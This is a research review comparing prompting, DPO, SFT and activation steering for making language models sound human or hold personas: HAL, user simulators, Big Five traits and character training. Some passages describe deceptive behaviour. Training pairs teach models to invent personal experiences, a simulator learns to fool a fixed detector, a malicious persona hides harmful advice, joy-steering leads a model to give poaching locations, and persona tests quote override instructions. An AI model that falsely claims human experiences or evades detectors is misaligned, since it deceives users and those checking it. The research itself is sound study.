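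GPT-5 read the same pairs of conversations and correctly identified the human 64.81% of the time. For each game, it also wrote three to five general statements about what distinguished the human, for a total of 2,735 statements. Many repeated each other, so Hasan and his co-authors grouped similar statements and used a language model to condense the groups into 32 traits, such as "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining".

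GPT-5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait, and a logistic regression learned a weight for each. The regression adds up the weighted ratings and turns the sum into a probability with σ, the function that DPO's preference model also uses:

score = w₁ · a₁ + w₂ · a₂ + … + b

probability that the speaker is human = σ(score)

The a's are the ratings, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant, −2.662. With all 32 traits, the regression correctly classified 77.47% of the conversations it had not been trained on. With only the 16 traits that had the largest weights, positive or negative, the figure was 77.12%, so Hasan and colleagues used those 16.

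Suppose GPT-5 rates a conversation 3 on all sixteen traits. The score is then −1.39, which means a 20% chance that the speaker is human. Brevity has the largest weight, 1.3736, so raising its rating from 3 to 5 adds 2 × 1.3736 = 2.75 to the score and increases the probability to 80%. The trait "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has a weight of −0.7266, so raising its rating to 5 as well subtracts 1.45 from the score and lowers the probability to 48%.

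Nine of the sixteen regression weights are negative, including those for natural phrasing, humour, slang and follow-up questions. Each weight measures what a trait adds once the other fifteen ratings are known. The machines in these games were trying to pass as people, and they may have overdone the slang and jokes. Hasan and colleagues caution that the weights describe this dataset and are not a universal measure of human-likeness. A model trained on the score therefore learns mostly to be brief and make a few typos, which is narrower than learning to sound human.

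The score did carry over to a different setting. Hasan and colleagues applied it to 73 conversations between doctors and human patients and 73 between doctors and an AI patient. The human patients averaged −1.66 and the AI patient −4.68, and a randomly chosen human-patient conversation outscored a randomly chosen AI-patient one about 91% of the time. But this was a fairly easy test because the AI patient ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model.

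### From the score to preference pairs

To make training data, Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write biographies for 1,800 invented patients, each with an illness and a reason to see a doctor. Eight models, among them GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-405B, then wrote complete conversations between these patients and a doctor, seven per patient and 12,600 in total. GPT-5 rated the patient's side of each conversation. Hasan and colleagues kept 7,175 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least half a standard deviation, and used the higher-scoring conversation in each pair as the chosen example.

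Every conversation came from the same prompt template, unlike in Butcher's method, and the score determined the ranking. This makes it possible to train towards a style that nobody can describe well enough to prompt for. But no person wrote any of the chosen conversations, and the ranking partly reflects which model wrote them. Llama-3.1-405B averaged −2.69 and GPT-4.1 averaged −5.38, so the model in training could lower its DPO loss somewhat just by sounding more like Llama and less like GPT-4.1.

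Hasan and colleagues trained seven open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using DPO with LoRA and a β of 0.1. The score rose for all seven, with no clear relation to model size. In Qwen2.5-14B, the model they examined most closely, brevity changed more than any other trait. Results on two emotional intelligence tests were mostly stable, and some smaller models improved.

### The test with people

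To test whether people also notice the difference reflected in GPT-5's scores, 69 participants in the United States played the doctor and chatted with two simulated patients side by side. Both patients had the same persona prompt, but each ran on a different one of three models: the original Qwen2.5-14B, the trained version, and GPT-4o-mini. Participants then chose the patient who seemed more human. If they answered "certainly", the preferred model got one point. If they answered "likely", it got 0.75 and the other model got 0.25. A tie gave each model half a point. The win rate below is the average number of points, and Elo is the rating system used in chess.

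| | Comparisons | Win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after DPO | 227 | 61.78% | 1,557 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before DPO | 207 | 53.62% | 1,519 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.29% | 1,424 |

Each of the 326 comparisons appears in two rows, and the row totals imply that only 108 of them set the trained Qwen against the original, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of DPO. Hasan and colleagues don't report that result separately, and it can't be worked out from the win rates. Those rates are consistent with a tie between the two versions, if the trained one took 72% of the points against GPT-4o-mini and the original took 58%. The Elo ratings suggest that the trained version won about 55% of the points against the original. That is roughly six points more than an even split, which may be due to chance.

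The trained Qwen's lead over GPT-4o-mini is much larger, at 133 Elo points, but the original Qwen already led by 96 before training. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, so we can't infer much from this lead about how well a strong closed model could do with the same persona prompt.

Of the 55 participants who explained how they had decided, 22 mentioned brevity, so short replies probably helped the trained model. But a prompt can also make replies shorter, as the radio prompt of Cho and colleagues did. Hasan and colleagues did not test the original Qwen with a prompt describing the traits in their score, and such a prompt might have closed the gap.

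HAL also skipped SFT, both because the models already followed the required format and to isolate the effect of the preference pairs. An SFT version trained only on the chosen conversations would have shown whether the rejected ones added anything. HAL is therefore good evidence that DPO can raise a learned style score, but only weak evidence that people notice, and it provides no evidence that DPO does this better than SFT.

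### Human-like and formal reply pairs

A simpler dataset produced a far larger effect. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) had Llama 3 405B write questions and Llama 3 70B answer each one twice. The chosen reply came from a system prompt asking for a natural, conversational answer, and the rejected reply came from one asking for a formal, impersonal answer. This gave 10,884 pairs on 256 topics. One pass of DPO over them took two to four hours on two graphics cards.

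Volunteers then compared the trained models with the originals and voted for the more human reply. The trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each won nearly 90% of the votes, and the trained Mistral Nemo won 79.6%. The 2,000 votes came mostly from high school students who were not native English speakers.

The original models were at a serious disadvantage when judged on sounding human, because many of the questions were about personal experiences and the models tended to answer that they were only language models. In a sample pair from the training data, the chosen reply passes on advice from "my grandma", while the rejected one explains that a language model has no personal experiences. The pairs therefore teach a model to invent personal experiences as well as to relax its tone. A developer who wants a friendly assistant may want only the relaxed tone, and would need pairs in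 which both replies are honest about coming from a machine.

Çalık and Akkus did not test an SFT version, and neither did HAL. They also didn't prompt the original models to answer like a person, although a prompt was enough to get such answers from Llama 3 70B. In HAL's test, where the untrained model had a persona prompt, the trained model's advantage was about 55 to 45, compared with 90 to 10 in Çalık and Akkus's test. The two tests used different models, pairs and voters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a prompt could have achieved much of what Çalık and Akkus achieved with DPO. Their training also lowered all three models' scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 3 to 9 points.

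### Learning from real users' messages

Neither dataset contains a message that a person wrote, but researchers who build user simulators have plenty of them. A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train a chatbot without recruiting people. Developers usually prompt an assistant model to act as the user, but assistants are trained to be thorough, polite and clear, and people typing into a chatbot often aren't.

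Three recent projects trained simulators on real chat logs and compared them with prompted closed models. All three used SFT, alone or followed by reinforcement learning. None used DPO, so their results help show whether training beats prompting but not whether DPO beats SFT. The same logs could supply preference pairs, with a real user's message as the chosen reply and a prompted model's attempt as the rejected one, but none of the projects tried this.

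In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) started with WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT. Ordinary SFT on this data would teach a model to write ChatGPT's replies. They instead trained Llama models to write the user's next message, given a one-line summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the real user had stopped writing. After removing near-duplicates, they had 343,951 conversations available for training.

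The prompted models had instructions to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos. The table compares two of them with the larger trained model, UserLM-8b. The first row comes from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of human authorship (Pangram) | 0.04% | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
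| Stayed in the user's role | 80.2% | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Kept to its original goal | 88.7% | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |
| Variety of wording in first messages | 66.1% | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |

Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulator stayed in the user's role. They had the user ask a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A real user would be unlikely to answer a question they had just asked, but GPT-4o did so in about 61% of cases. It continued to act as a helpful assistant despite the instruction to be the user. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on this test, so the more capable assistant was not the better simulated user. The prompted models also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had.

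Naous and colleagues found that the assistant version of a model was a worse starting point for this training than the raw version, which has only learned to continue text. This could matter for DPO, because developers usually apply it to an assistant, and β then keeps the trained model close to that assistant. If the goal is to write hurried messages like a real user's, the assistant's style may be very different from the target. This is not a firm rule, since the later UserLM-2.0 started from an assistant model and sounded more natural than UserLM-8b.

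More realistic simulated users also made the task harder. GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Some of that drop may be due to mistakes by UserLM-8b, which added demands that were not in the original task. A simulated user that forgets a requirement can also lower a good assistant's score.

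### Training against a detector

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix that forgetfulness. In their tests, UserLM-8b conveyed only 64% of what its task required. They trained their model, UserLM-2.0, with the same kind of SFT on a larger version of WildChat, and then with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for conveying the whole task, ending the conversation at the right moment, avoiding basic errors such as copying out the instructions, and sounding natural.

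To reward naturalness, Gul and colleagues trained a small detector to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. A simulated conversation earned the reward if the detector gave it a better than even chance of being real. They retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's newest output, so a trick that fooled the old detector soon stopped working. When they left the detector fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it with longer messages and fewer turns.

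The table compares UserLM-2.0 with its SFT-only version and with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most natural of the prompted models. The first three rows give average scores from three detectors, with higher scores meaning more humanlike. Gul and colleagues trained the first detector separately for each simulator, which makes it the strictest of the three. A conversation is valid if at least one detector classifies it as human and it also meets the standards for staying on task.

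| | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | SFT only | UserLM-2.0 (SFT, then reinforcement learning) | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on this simulator | 0.3 | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Detector trained on all simulators | 3.8 | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram | 8.3 | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Fooled at least one detector | 10.2% | 68.2% | 71.8% | 100% |
| Share of the task conveyed | 79.7% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
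| Mentions that repeat an earlier point | 52.4% | 40.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| Words per point conveyed | 83 | 54 | 59 | 34 |
| Valid conversations | 6.7% | 27.8% | 46.2% | 80.2% |

SFT on real messages accounts for most of the difference in naturalness between UserLM-2.0 and the prompted model. Reinforcement learning then made the simulator much better at its task, but also easier for two of the three detectors to recognise. On the strictest detector, its score fell from 25.3 to 9.4. The SFT version is arguably the better choice for a developer who only wants messages that sound human.

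The prompted models repeated themselves more than real users did. About 39% of the points real users made repeated earlier ones, compared with 51% to 65% for the four strongest prompted models. UserLM-2.0 matched the real users' rate almost exactly. Prompted models also tended to say too much at the start. Real users conveyed 56% of their task in the first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro conveyed 70% to 77%.

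Gul and colleagues also tried replacing the detector with LLM judges, which worked worse than using no naturalness reward. This matters for HAL, which relies on an LLM judge. Without a naturalness reward, 42.0% of conversations fooled at least one detector, compared with 14.0% when a judge rated naturalness from 1 to 5 and 24.5% when a judge tried to pick the real conversation out of two. Messages also grew to as many as 400 words per turn as the simulator learned to produce what the judge rewarded.

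HAL is less exposed to this problem. Its judge ranked a fixed set of conversations once, before training, so the model could not keep searching for new ways to score well. GPT-5 is also a stronger judge than the 9-billion-parameter model that Gul and colleagues used, and HAL's weights came from real human conversations. The model could still exaggerate whatever the judge had favoured in the pairs, especially since it trained on them ten times.

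### High style ratings, but easy to detect

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They first used SFT on 21.2 million examples of human messages, then on 2,155 conversations in which users had recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the answer. In this second round, the model learned to write such a thought privately before its message. They then used reinforcement learning, with one task that rewarded 13 kinds of awkward behaviour found in real conversations, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard that the user never mentioned.

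These simulators and three prompted closed models had apparently contradictory results on a benchmark called SimulatorArena. It rates how closely a simulated user's writing and manner of interacting resemble a real user's, from 1 to 5. A judge also tries to tell simulated conversations from human ones. Phan and colleagues report how far the judge's accuracy is from the 50% expected from guessing, and the last column converts this back into accuracy.

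| | Writing style | Interaction style | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 3.92 | 3.90 | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 3.88 | 3.91 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 3.81 | 3.92 | 98.7% |
| MIMESIS-9B | 3.70 | 3.73 | 88.7% |

The prompted models got higher ratings for both kinds of style, yet the judge found them easier to detect. A style rating measures overall resemblance, so a model can score well and still have one habit that real users don't have. A judge who only has to tell the model from real users can rely on that habit. For example, a simulated user might get the spelling, tone and length right but always answer every question the assistant asks.

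RealUserSim, another benchmark in the same study, checks whether simulated conversations match real ones in five respects, and its results suggest where such habits may appear. Claude Opus 5 and MIMESIS-9B both matched the user's persona closely (96.0% and 99.4%), but Claude Opus 5 scored much lower than MIMESIS-9B on how information passes back and forth (69.5% against 91.3%) and on pacing (72.5% against 91.2%). These patterns develop over several turns, and a prompt that describes how people write may not affect them much.

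The contradiction is limited. Prompted models don't lead on every measure of style, since MIMESIS-9B led on linguistic style in RealUserSim, with 89.5% against 72.5% for Claude Opus 5. The small model also wasn't hard to detect, as the judge was still right almost nine times out of ten. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 was 3.6 points, with margins of error of 0.7 and 1.9 points on the two results.

The difference matters when companies use simulated users to test a product. In a customer-service benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when prompted closed models played the users. A company that relied on such a test would greatly overestimate how well its agent would do with actual customers.

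### How far prompting takes closed models

All three projects used software to judge whether text sounded human, and people are easier to convince. Hasan and colleagues recount that in the Turing tests behind HAL, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of comparisons, though Jones and Bergen could steer that model only by prompting it. A simulated patient has to convince a medical student for only a few minutes, so a strong closed model with a good prompt may be enough without further training. Simulated customers for a large test have to behave like real customers as a group, and for that purpose the evidence favours training on real messages.

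The prompts in these comparisons could probably be better. In their opening prompt, Gul and colleagues told the closed models that users make typos, punctuate carelessly and avoid typing more than they must. They also told the models to spread information over several turns, but the prompt included no real messages to imitate. Few-shot prompting with WildChat messages would have been a stronger test, particularly as the trained simulators had learned from the same collection.

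Prompting also worked better on simple tasks. When the user had one thing to ask for, GPT-5.6 Sol fooled at least one detector in 36% of conversations, but with seven things to convey, it did so in 3%. UserLM-2.0's rate also fell on the longer tasks, from 95% to 53%. UserLM-2.0 is also far cheaper to run. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that gap comes from the closed model's higher cost per conversation, and a smaller part from how few of its conversations were valid.

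## Personality traits in conversation

Developers who want a chatbot to sound human also have to decide what kind of person it should sound like. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). People's traits show in their language. For example, extraverts use more social and cheerful words, and conscientious people swear less.

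The Big Five are convenient for experiments on style because researchers can try to push each trait up or down and then measure the result with a standard questionnaire. These questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as "I am talkative". A language model can answer them too, but one that agrees it is talkative won't necessarily talk much.

### From Facebook posts to preference pairs

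In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared prompting, SFT and DPO on all of the Big Five traits. They wanted training data that reflected how people with different personalities write, so they started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its author's scores on the five traits. For each trait, they labelled the top third of the posts "high" and the bottom third "low", then fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B to complete a post at either level from its first five words. These copies wrote like Facebook users, with outputs such as "rusted root at the lilac festival", but couldn't hold a conversation.

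Li and colleagues therefore used the small models to steer a larger one, Llama-3-70B. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one, and the method adds the two models' scores together:

combined score = score from the 70B model + 0.5 × score from the small model

The large model keeps the reply coherent while the small one steers it towards the trait. Together, they replied to opening lines from 10,000 everyday scenes in SODA, a dataset that GPT-3.5 generated. They wrote ten replies to each line, one high and one low for each trait, for a total of 100,000. In one scene, Sharif asks a friend he has just helped how they are feeling. The disagreeable reply starts with "Save it, Sharif," while the highly agreeable one thanks him for his kindness.

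People wrote the Facebook posts, and models wrote the scenes and replies. Two graduate students compared 200 of the steered replies with replies that Llama-3-70B wrote when given a prompt naming the trait and level. They judged that the steered reply expressed the trait better in 50.3% of comparisons, worse in 10.0%, and equally well in the rest.

For DPO, the chosen and rejected replies answer the same opening line, but the chosen reply has the wanted level of a trait and the rejected reply has the opposite level. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), which trains models to write essays in a given personality, uses less extreme pairs. Its rejected essay can come from any writer whose five-trait profile differs from the target, even in just one trait. According to the study, a model trained only on exact opposites would not learn these smaller differences.

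### Questionnaire scores

Li and colleagues tested two simple prompts, one with a single line such as "You are a person with high openness" and one with ten sample replies from the dataset. They also trained models with SFT and DPO, using LoRA and a β of 0.1. The trained models still had the trait and level in their prompt during the test, so the study compares a one-line prompt with a similar prompt plus training. Butcher's method instead removes the instruction so that the style becomes the model's default.

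The models answered two questionnaires, the 44-question BFI and the 120-question IPIP-NEO, both of which score each trait from 1 to 5. The table gives the average score over the five traits, first for high targets and then for low ones. It also includes two fuller prompts from the paper's appendix.

| | 8B, BFI | 8B, IPIP-NEO | 70B, BFI | 70B, IPIP-NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
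| Ten sample replies | – | – | 4.1 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 2.3 |
| One-line prompt | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| Description by GPT-4o, about 50 words | 4.9 / 1.6 | 4.6 / 1.7 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.8 / 1.5 |
| List of adjectives | 4.9 / 2.1 | 4.7 / 1.5 | 5.0 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| SFT | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO | 4.6 / 1.6 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training beats prompting, with no substantial difference between SFT and DPO. However, DPO's lead over the one-line prompt is small. It widened the gap between high and low scores by only 0.2 points on each questionnaire with the 70B model, and by 0.3 points on the BFI and not at all on the IPIP-NEO with the 8B model. The fuller prompts often did better than DPO. GPT-4o's description beat it on both questionnaires with the 8B model, and the list of adjectives matched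 or beat it on both with the 70B model.

Li and colleagues set the fuller prompts aside because they share many words with the questionnaires. The adjectives for high extraversion include "talkative" and "assertive", so a model could get a high score by repeating its prompt. This objection is reasonable, but it is also a reason to doubt the questionnaires, since anyone who wanted a talkative chatbot would naturally put "talkative" in the prompt.

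Closed models also did well with the one-line prompt. GPT-4o averaged 4.9 for high targets and 1.5 for low ones on the BFI, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.0 and 1.3, about the same as the trained 70B Llama.

The ten sample replies worked much worse, perhaps because that prompt never names the trait. When Li and colleagues gave the same samples to the trained 70B models, the BFI scores fell to 4.2 and 2.1 for SFT and 4.2 and 2.0 for DPO, hardly better than the untrained model's 4.1 and 2.2. If the samples replaced the line naming the trait, the trained models depended heavily on that line.

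DPO moved neuroticism the wrong way on one questionnaire. When the target was low neuroticism, the 8B DPO model scored 3.7 on the IPIP-NEO, compared with 3.0 for the untrained model. It scored almost the same, 3.8, when the target was high neuroticism. Yet on the BFI, which is meant to measure the same trait, the DPO model's score for low neuroticism was 1.1, close to the minimum. DPO also had trouble lowering extraversion in the 8B model, which scored 2.5 on the BFI, while the one-line prompt brought it down to 1.9.

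Li and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduced the correlations between personality traits found in people. They measured the distance between the trait correlations in each method's IPIP-NEO scores and those of about 619,000 people, where 0 is a perfect match. SFT came closest, at 1.55, while DPO (2.06) was only slightly closer than prompting (2.10).

### Questionnaire answers and actual replies

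Li and colleagues also had the models reply to new scenes from SODA. A classifier then judged whether each reply showed the intended level of the trait. DPO did best, by a statistically significant margin, while SFT and the one-line prompt did about equally well. This is better evidence for DPO than the questionnaire results because it comes from what the models wrote in conversation. DPO may have done better because it trains on pairs of replies that answer the same line and differ mainly in the trait.

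However, the classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the small steering models, so it may have given high scores to Facebook habits that DPO exaggerated, whether or not a person would notice more extraversion or anxiety. It classified 93.8% of unseen posts correctly, but a version trained on student essays classified only 50% to 60% of other essays correctly, not much better than guessing. Li and colleagues had people rate the training data but not the trained models' replies.

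Later work gives stronger reasons to distrust questionnaires as a measure of style. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave the BFI to 11 models. When the models were given personas, their answers to related questions were about as consistent as people's, but the correlation between these answers and the models' behaviour was only 0.06 to 0.07. A model can use the meaning of "extravert" to agree with every extraverted statement, which makes its answers consistent even if its conversation doesn't change.

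The same study found that self-descriptions can affect behaviour while they remain in the conversation. Several models avoided deferring to the user when their questionnaire answers were still in the conversation, but often deferred in a separate one. A researcher who asks for a self-description and then tests behaviour in the same chat could therefore overestimate how well the two agree.

Asking a model directly about how it talks may not solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses statements such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language". It compares the models' answers with 2,500 replies to test prompts and still finds a gap. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already reported a similar mismatch.

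A more direct approach is to rate the conversation itself. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge reads a whole dialogue and scores each trait from 1 to 5, using only what the speaker said and giving a 3 if the evidence is weak. The judge may be biased, but it does rate how the speaker talks.

### Prompts, training and changes to activations

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* adds a fourth method to the comparison, vector injection, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers take the average activations for text with a quality, such as anger, and subtract the average for text without it. The difference is a vector v, which they add to the activations h at chosen layers while the model writes:

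new h = h + c · v / ‖v‖

Dividing the vector by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, so the number c sets the strength. The study varied the strength with words such as "little" and "very intense" for prompting, and with the number of training steps for SFT and DPO.

Most of the experiments concern emotions. The table shows representative results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged the emotion in free text and rated fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. In the multiple-choice test, Llama had to pick the target emotion as its own.

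| | Emotion shown in free text | Multiple choice | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector injection, two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Few-shot prompting ranked as the most expressive method and DPO as the least. Five of the researchers also compared pairs of outputs themselves and again ranked few-shot prompting first, followed by injection into the middle layers.

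Prompting offered little control over intensity, since going from medium to high raised the few-shot result only from 84.6% to 87.3%. Injection gave smoother control, but strong settings damaged the text. Injecting into every layer reached 92.4%, with a coherence score of just 1.7.

DPO was the hardest to control. On Gemma 3 4B, the share of replies showing the target emotion rose from 44.1% after 128 steps to 60.6% after 2,048, then dropped to 37.8% after 4,096. Fluency fell from 4.2 to 2.2 over the same steps. With SFT on the same model, the share rose from 77.0% to 83.6% between 1,024 and 4,096 steps, and fluency hardly changed. The DPO pairs contain no disagreement to limit the margin, so longer training can keep changing the model.

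The ranking of SFT above DPO depends heavily on the data, though. The SFT model in the table was trained on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO model was trained on social media posts. When both methods used the posts, SFT showed the right emotion 33.7% of the time and DPO 49.4%. On short first-person descriptions of feelings, the rates were 5.5% for SFT and 14.3% for DPO. These runs also differed in length, with 1,024 steps for SFT and 256 for DPO, but they don't suggest that SFT is generally better. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* reports no DPO results on the rewritten sentences, even though each has a neutral version that could serve as the rejected reply.

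The personality experiments used training data that was even less suitable for teaching a way of talking. Each example pairs a question about whether the model agrees with a statement, such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things", with a reply of just "Yes" or "No". SFT and DPO on this data largely taught the model to answer a questionnaire. For extraversion, both methods did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but poorly when the model had to describe how it would handle a situation or write a short essay.

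Among the prompting methods, few-shot prompting produced the widest gap between introverted and extraverted essays. On the situation test, however, nearly every answer scored the maximum of 5, which suggests that the model was exaggerating the trait. Injection into the middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on both tests. The essay scores are rough because the classifier that produced them was only 60.8% accurate on human essays.

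Prompting was generally the strongest method across all five traits, but even strong prompts had limited success with neuroticism and agreeableness in the situations. The study suggests this is because developers train assistants to be calm and agreeable. DPO's weak results on essays and situations are consistent with its lead in Li and colleagues' conversations, where the model had trained on full replies.

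### Effects on reasoning and safety

Li and colleagues tested whether a personality changes how well a model reasons. Across five areas, from mathematics to social reasoning, the untrained 70B model averaged 54.5%. The high-trait versions averaged 49.7% with the one-line prompt, 60.1% after SFT and 48.3% after DPO. The low-trait versions averaged 50.1%, 59.1% and 53.4% respectively.

Nearly all of SFT's improvement comes from common-sense questions, especially those in CommonsenseQA, where the untrained model scored 27.0% and the high-trait SFT models averaged 77.4%. Each question has five options, so the untrained model was barely above chance. A model of this size should score far higher, so SFT probably taught it to answer in the expected form, which makes the improvement less impressive. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SFT lowered the score slightly, from 74.5% to 72.6% for high traits,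 while DPO lowered it to 43.6%.

The choice of trait sometimes mattered more than the method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 70B DPO model scored 91.0% with low neuroticism and 15.2% with high neuroticism. The one-line prompt produced a similar drop, from 89.4% to 26.0%, but the SFT model's score fell much less, from 87.3% to 76.0%. Li and colleagues compare this pattern to the way anxiety can interfere with people's thinking. The 8B model doesn't fit this explanation, since its DPO version scored higher across the tests with high neuroticism (42.4%) than with low (23.4%).

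SFT could also harm performance where DPO did not. The 8B model solved 64.7% of GSM8K problems before training. The versions trained to show high levels of a trait solved an average of 14.5% after SFT and 70.6% after DPO.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* looked at trustworthiness instead. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards anger made its language more toxic but also made it somewhat less likely to leak private information. Steering it towards joy made it easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. When asked where to find protected species for poaching, the joyful version listed gorillas, sea turtles and manatees with their locations, while the angry and unsteered versions refused.

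Personality traits had side effects too, and some were hard to predict. Injecting agreeableness made the model agree with stereotypes more often, and SFT for neuroticism weakened its resistance to forbidden requests. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, because the automatic graders sometimes marked correct answers wrong for their emotional wording. The trustworthiness results for personality cover only prompting, injection and SFT, so they don't show whether DPO would have had the same side effects.

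## Assistant personas and fictional characters

Developers usually give a chatbot a persona by describing it in the system prompt. Some users tell the chatbot to drop the persona, and in a long conversation it can drift back to ordinary assistant prose without being asked. To make the persona more persistent, a developer can train it into the model's weights or train the model to follow whatever its system prompt says. Fictional characters are harder to portray because a faithful portrayal has to change as the story goes on.

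### Training a persona into the weights

Large AI companies shape their assistants' personas through what they call character training, but they have published few details about it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small open-weight assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on eleven personas. Most are ways of talking, such as sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant or over-apologetic. Three concern values: a loving persona, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first, and a malicious one, meant for safety research, that hides harmful suggestions in advice that looks helpful.

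Each persona starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".

The next stage turns the constitution into preference pairs. The teacher is a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its system prompt. It reasons before replying, and the researchers write the opening of that reasoning so that it starts with how to express the traits. The teacher's replies are used as the chosen responses. The rejected responses come from the model in training, which answers the same questions without persona instructions. Some of the questions come from LIMA, a general instruction dataset, and others are new and designed to bring out each statement in the constitution. The training data leave out the system prompt and the reasoning, as in context distillation,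 so the persona becomes the model's default.

Maiya and colleagues then train with β at 0.1 and two additions to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + 0.1 × SFT loss on the chosen reply + KL penalty

Strictly speaking, this stage is DPO with a small SFT term added. DPO alone can let the probability of the chosen replies fall, and the SFT term works against this. The KL penalty applies at every token and keeps training stable.

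In the last stage, the model trains with SFT on 12,000 of its own reflections. With the constitution back in its prompt, it answers ten requests, such as one for a diary entry and one for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The nonchalant Llama wrote in its biography that its name stands for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two sarcastic copies discussed in great detail watching paint dry. Maiya and colleagues hoped that these texts would fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

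To measure the result without questionnaires, the researchers told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which, and an LLM judge inferred from the reply which one it had chosen. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona, so the same training method had given three different assistants nearly the same character.

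### Pushing the model out of character

To test how robust the personas were, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 questions, each followed by one of eight instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier tried to identify the persona from the reply. Personas set by a system prompt were the most fragile, and the models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which is the same idea as the vector injection in the personality experiments, worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The fully trained models did best on average, ahead of versions that had only been through the DPO stage.

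This test puts prompting at a disadvantage. One of the eight instructions is to ignore "any previous stylistic instructions", which would include a prompted model's persona, but a trained model has no such instructions in its prompt. Another is to respond in the way that feels most like itself, which for a trained model could well mean the persona. The result shows that training changed the default, as intended. It is less clear that a developer should want this much persistence, because some of the instructions are reasonable requests. A user tired of sarcasm who asks for a neutral tone may get it from the prompted chatbot but not from the trained one.

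Another test imitates a conversation that has already drifted. The original model answers the first question in its usual style, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model writes the next reply. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score for recognising the persona in that reply. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed personas and false identifications. The other rows come from a separate comparison and show how often the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, rated the fully trained model's reply as more coherent than the alternative.

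| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised after the DPO stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
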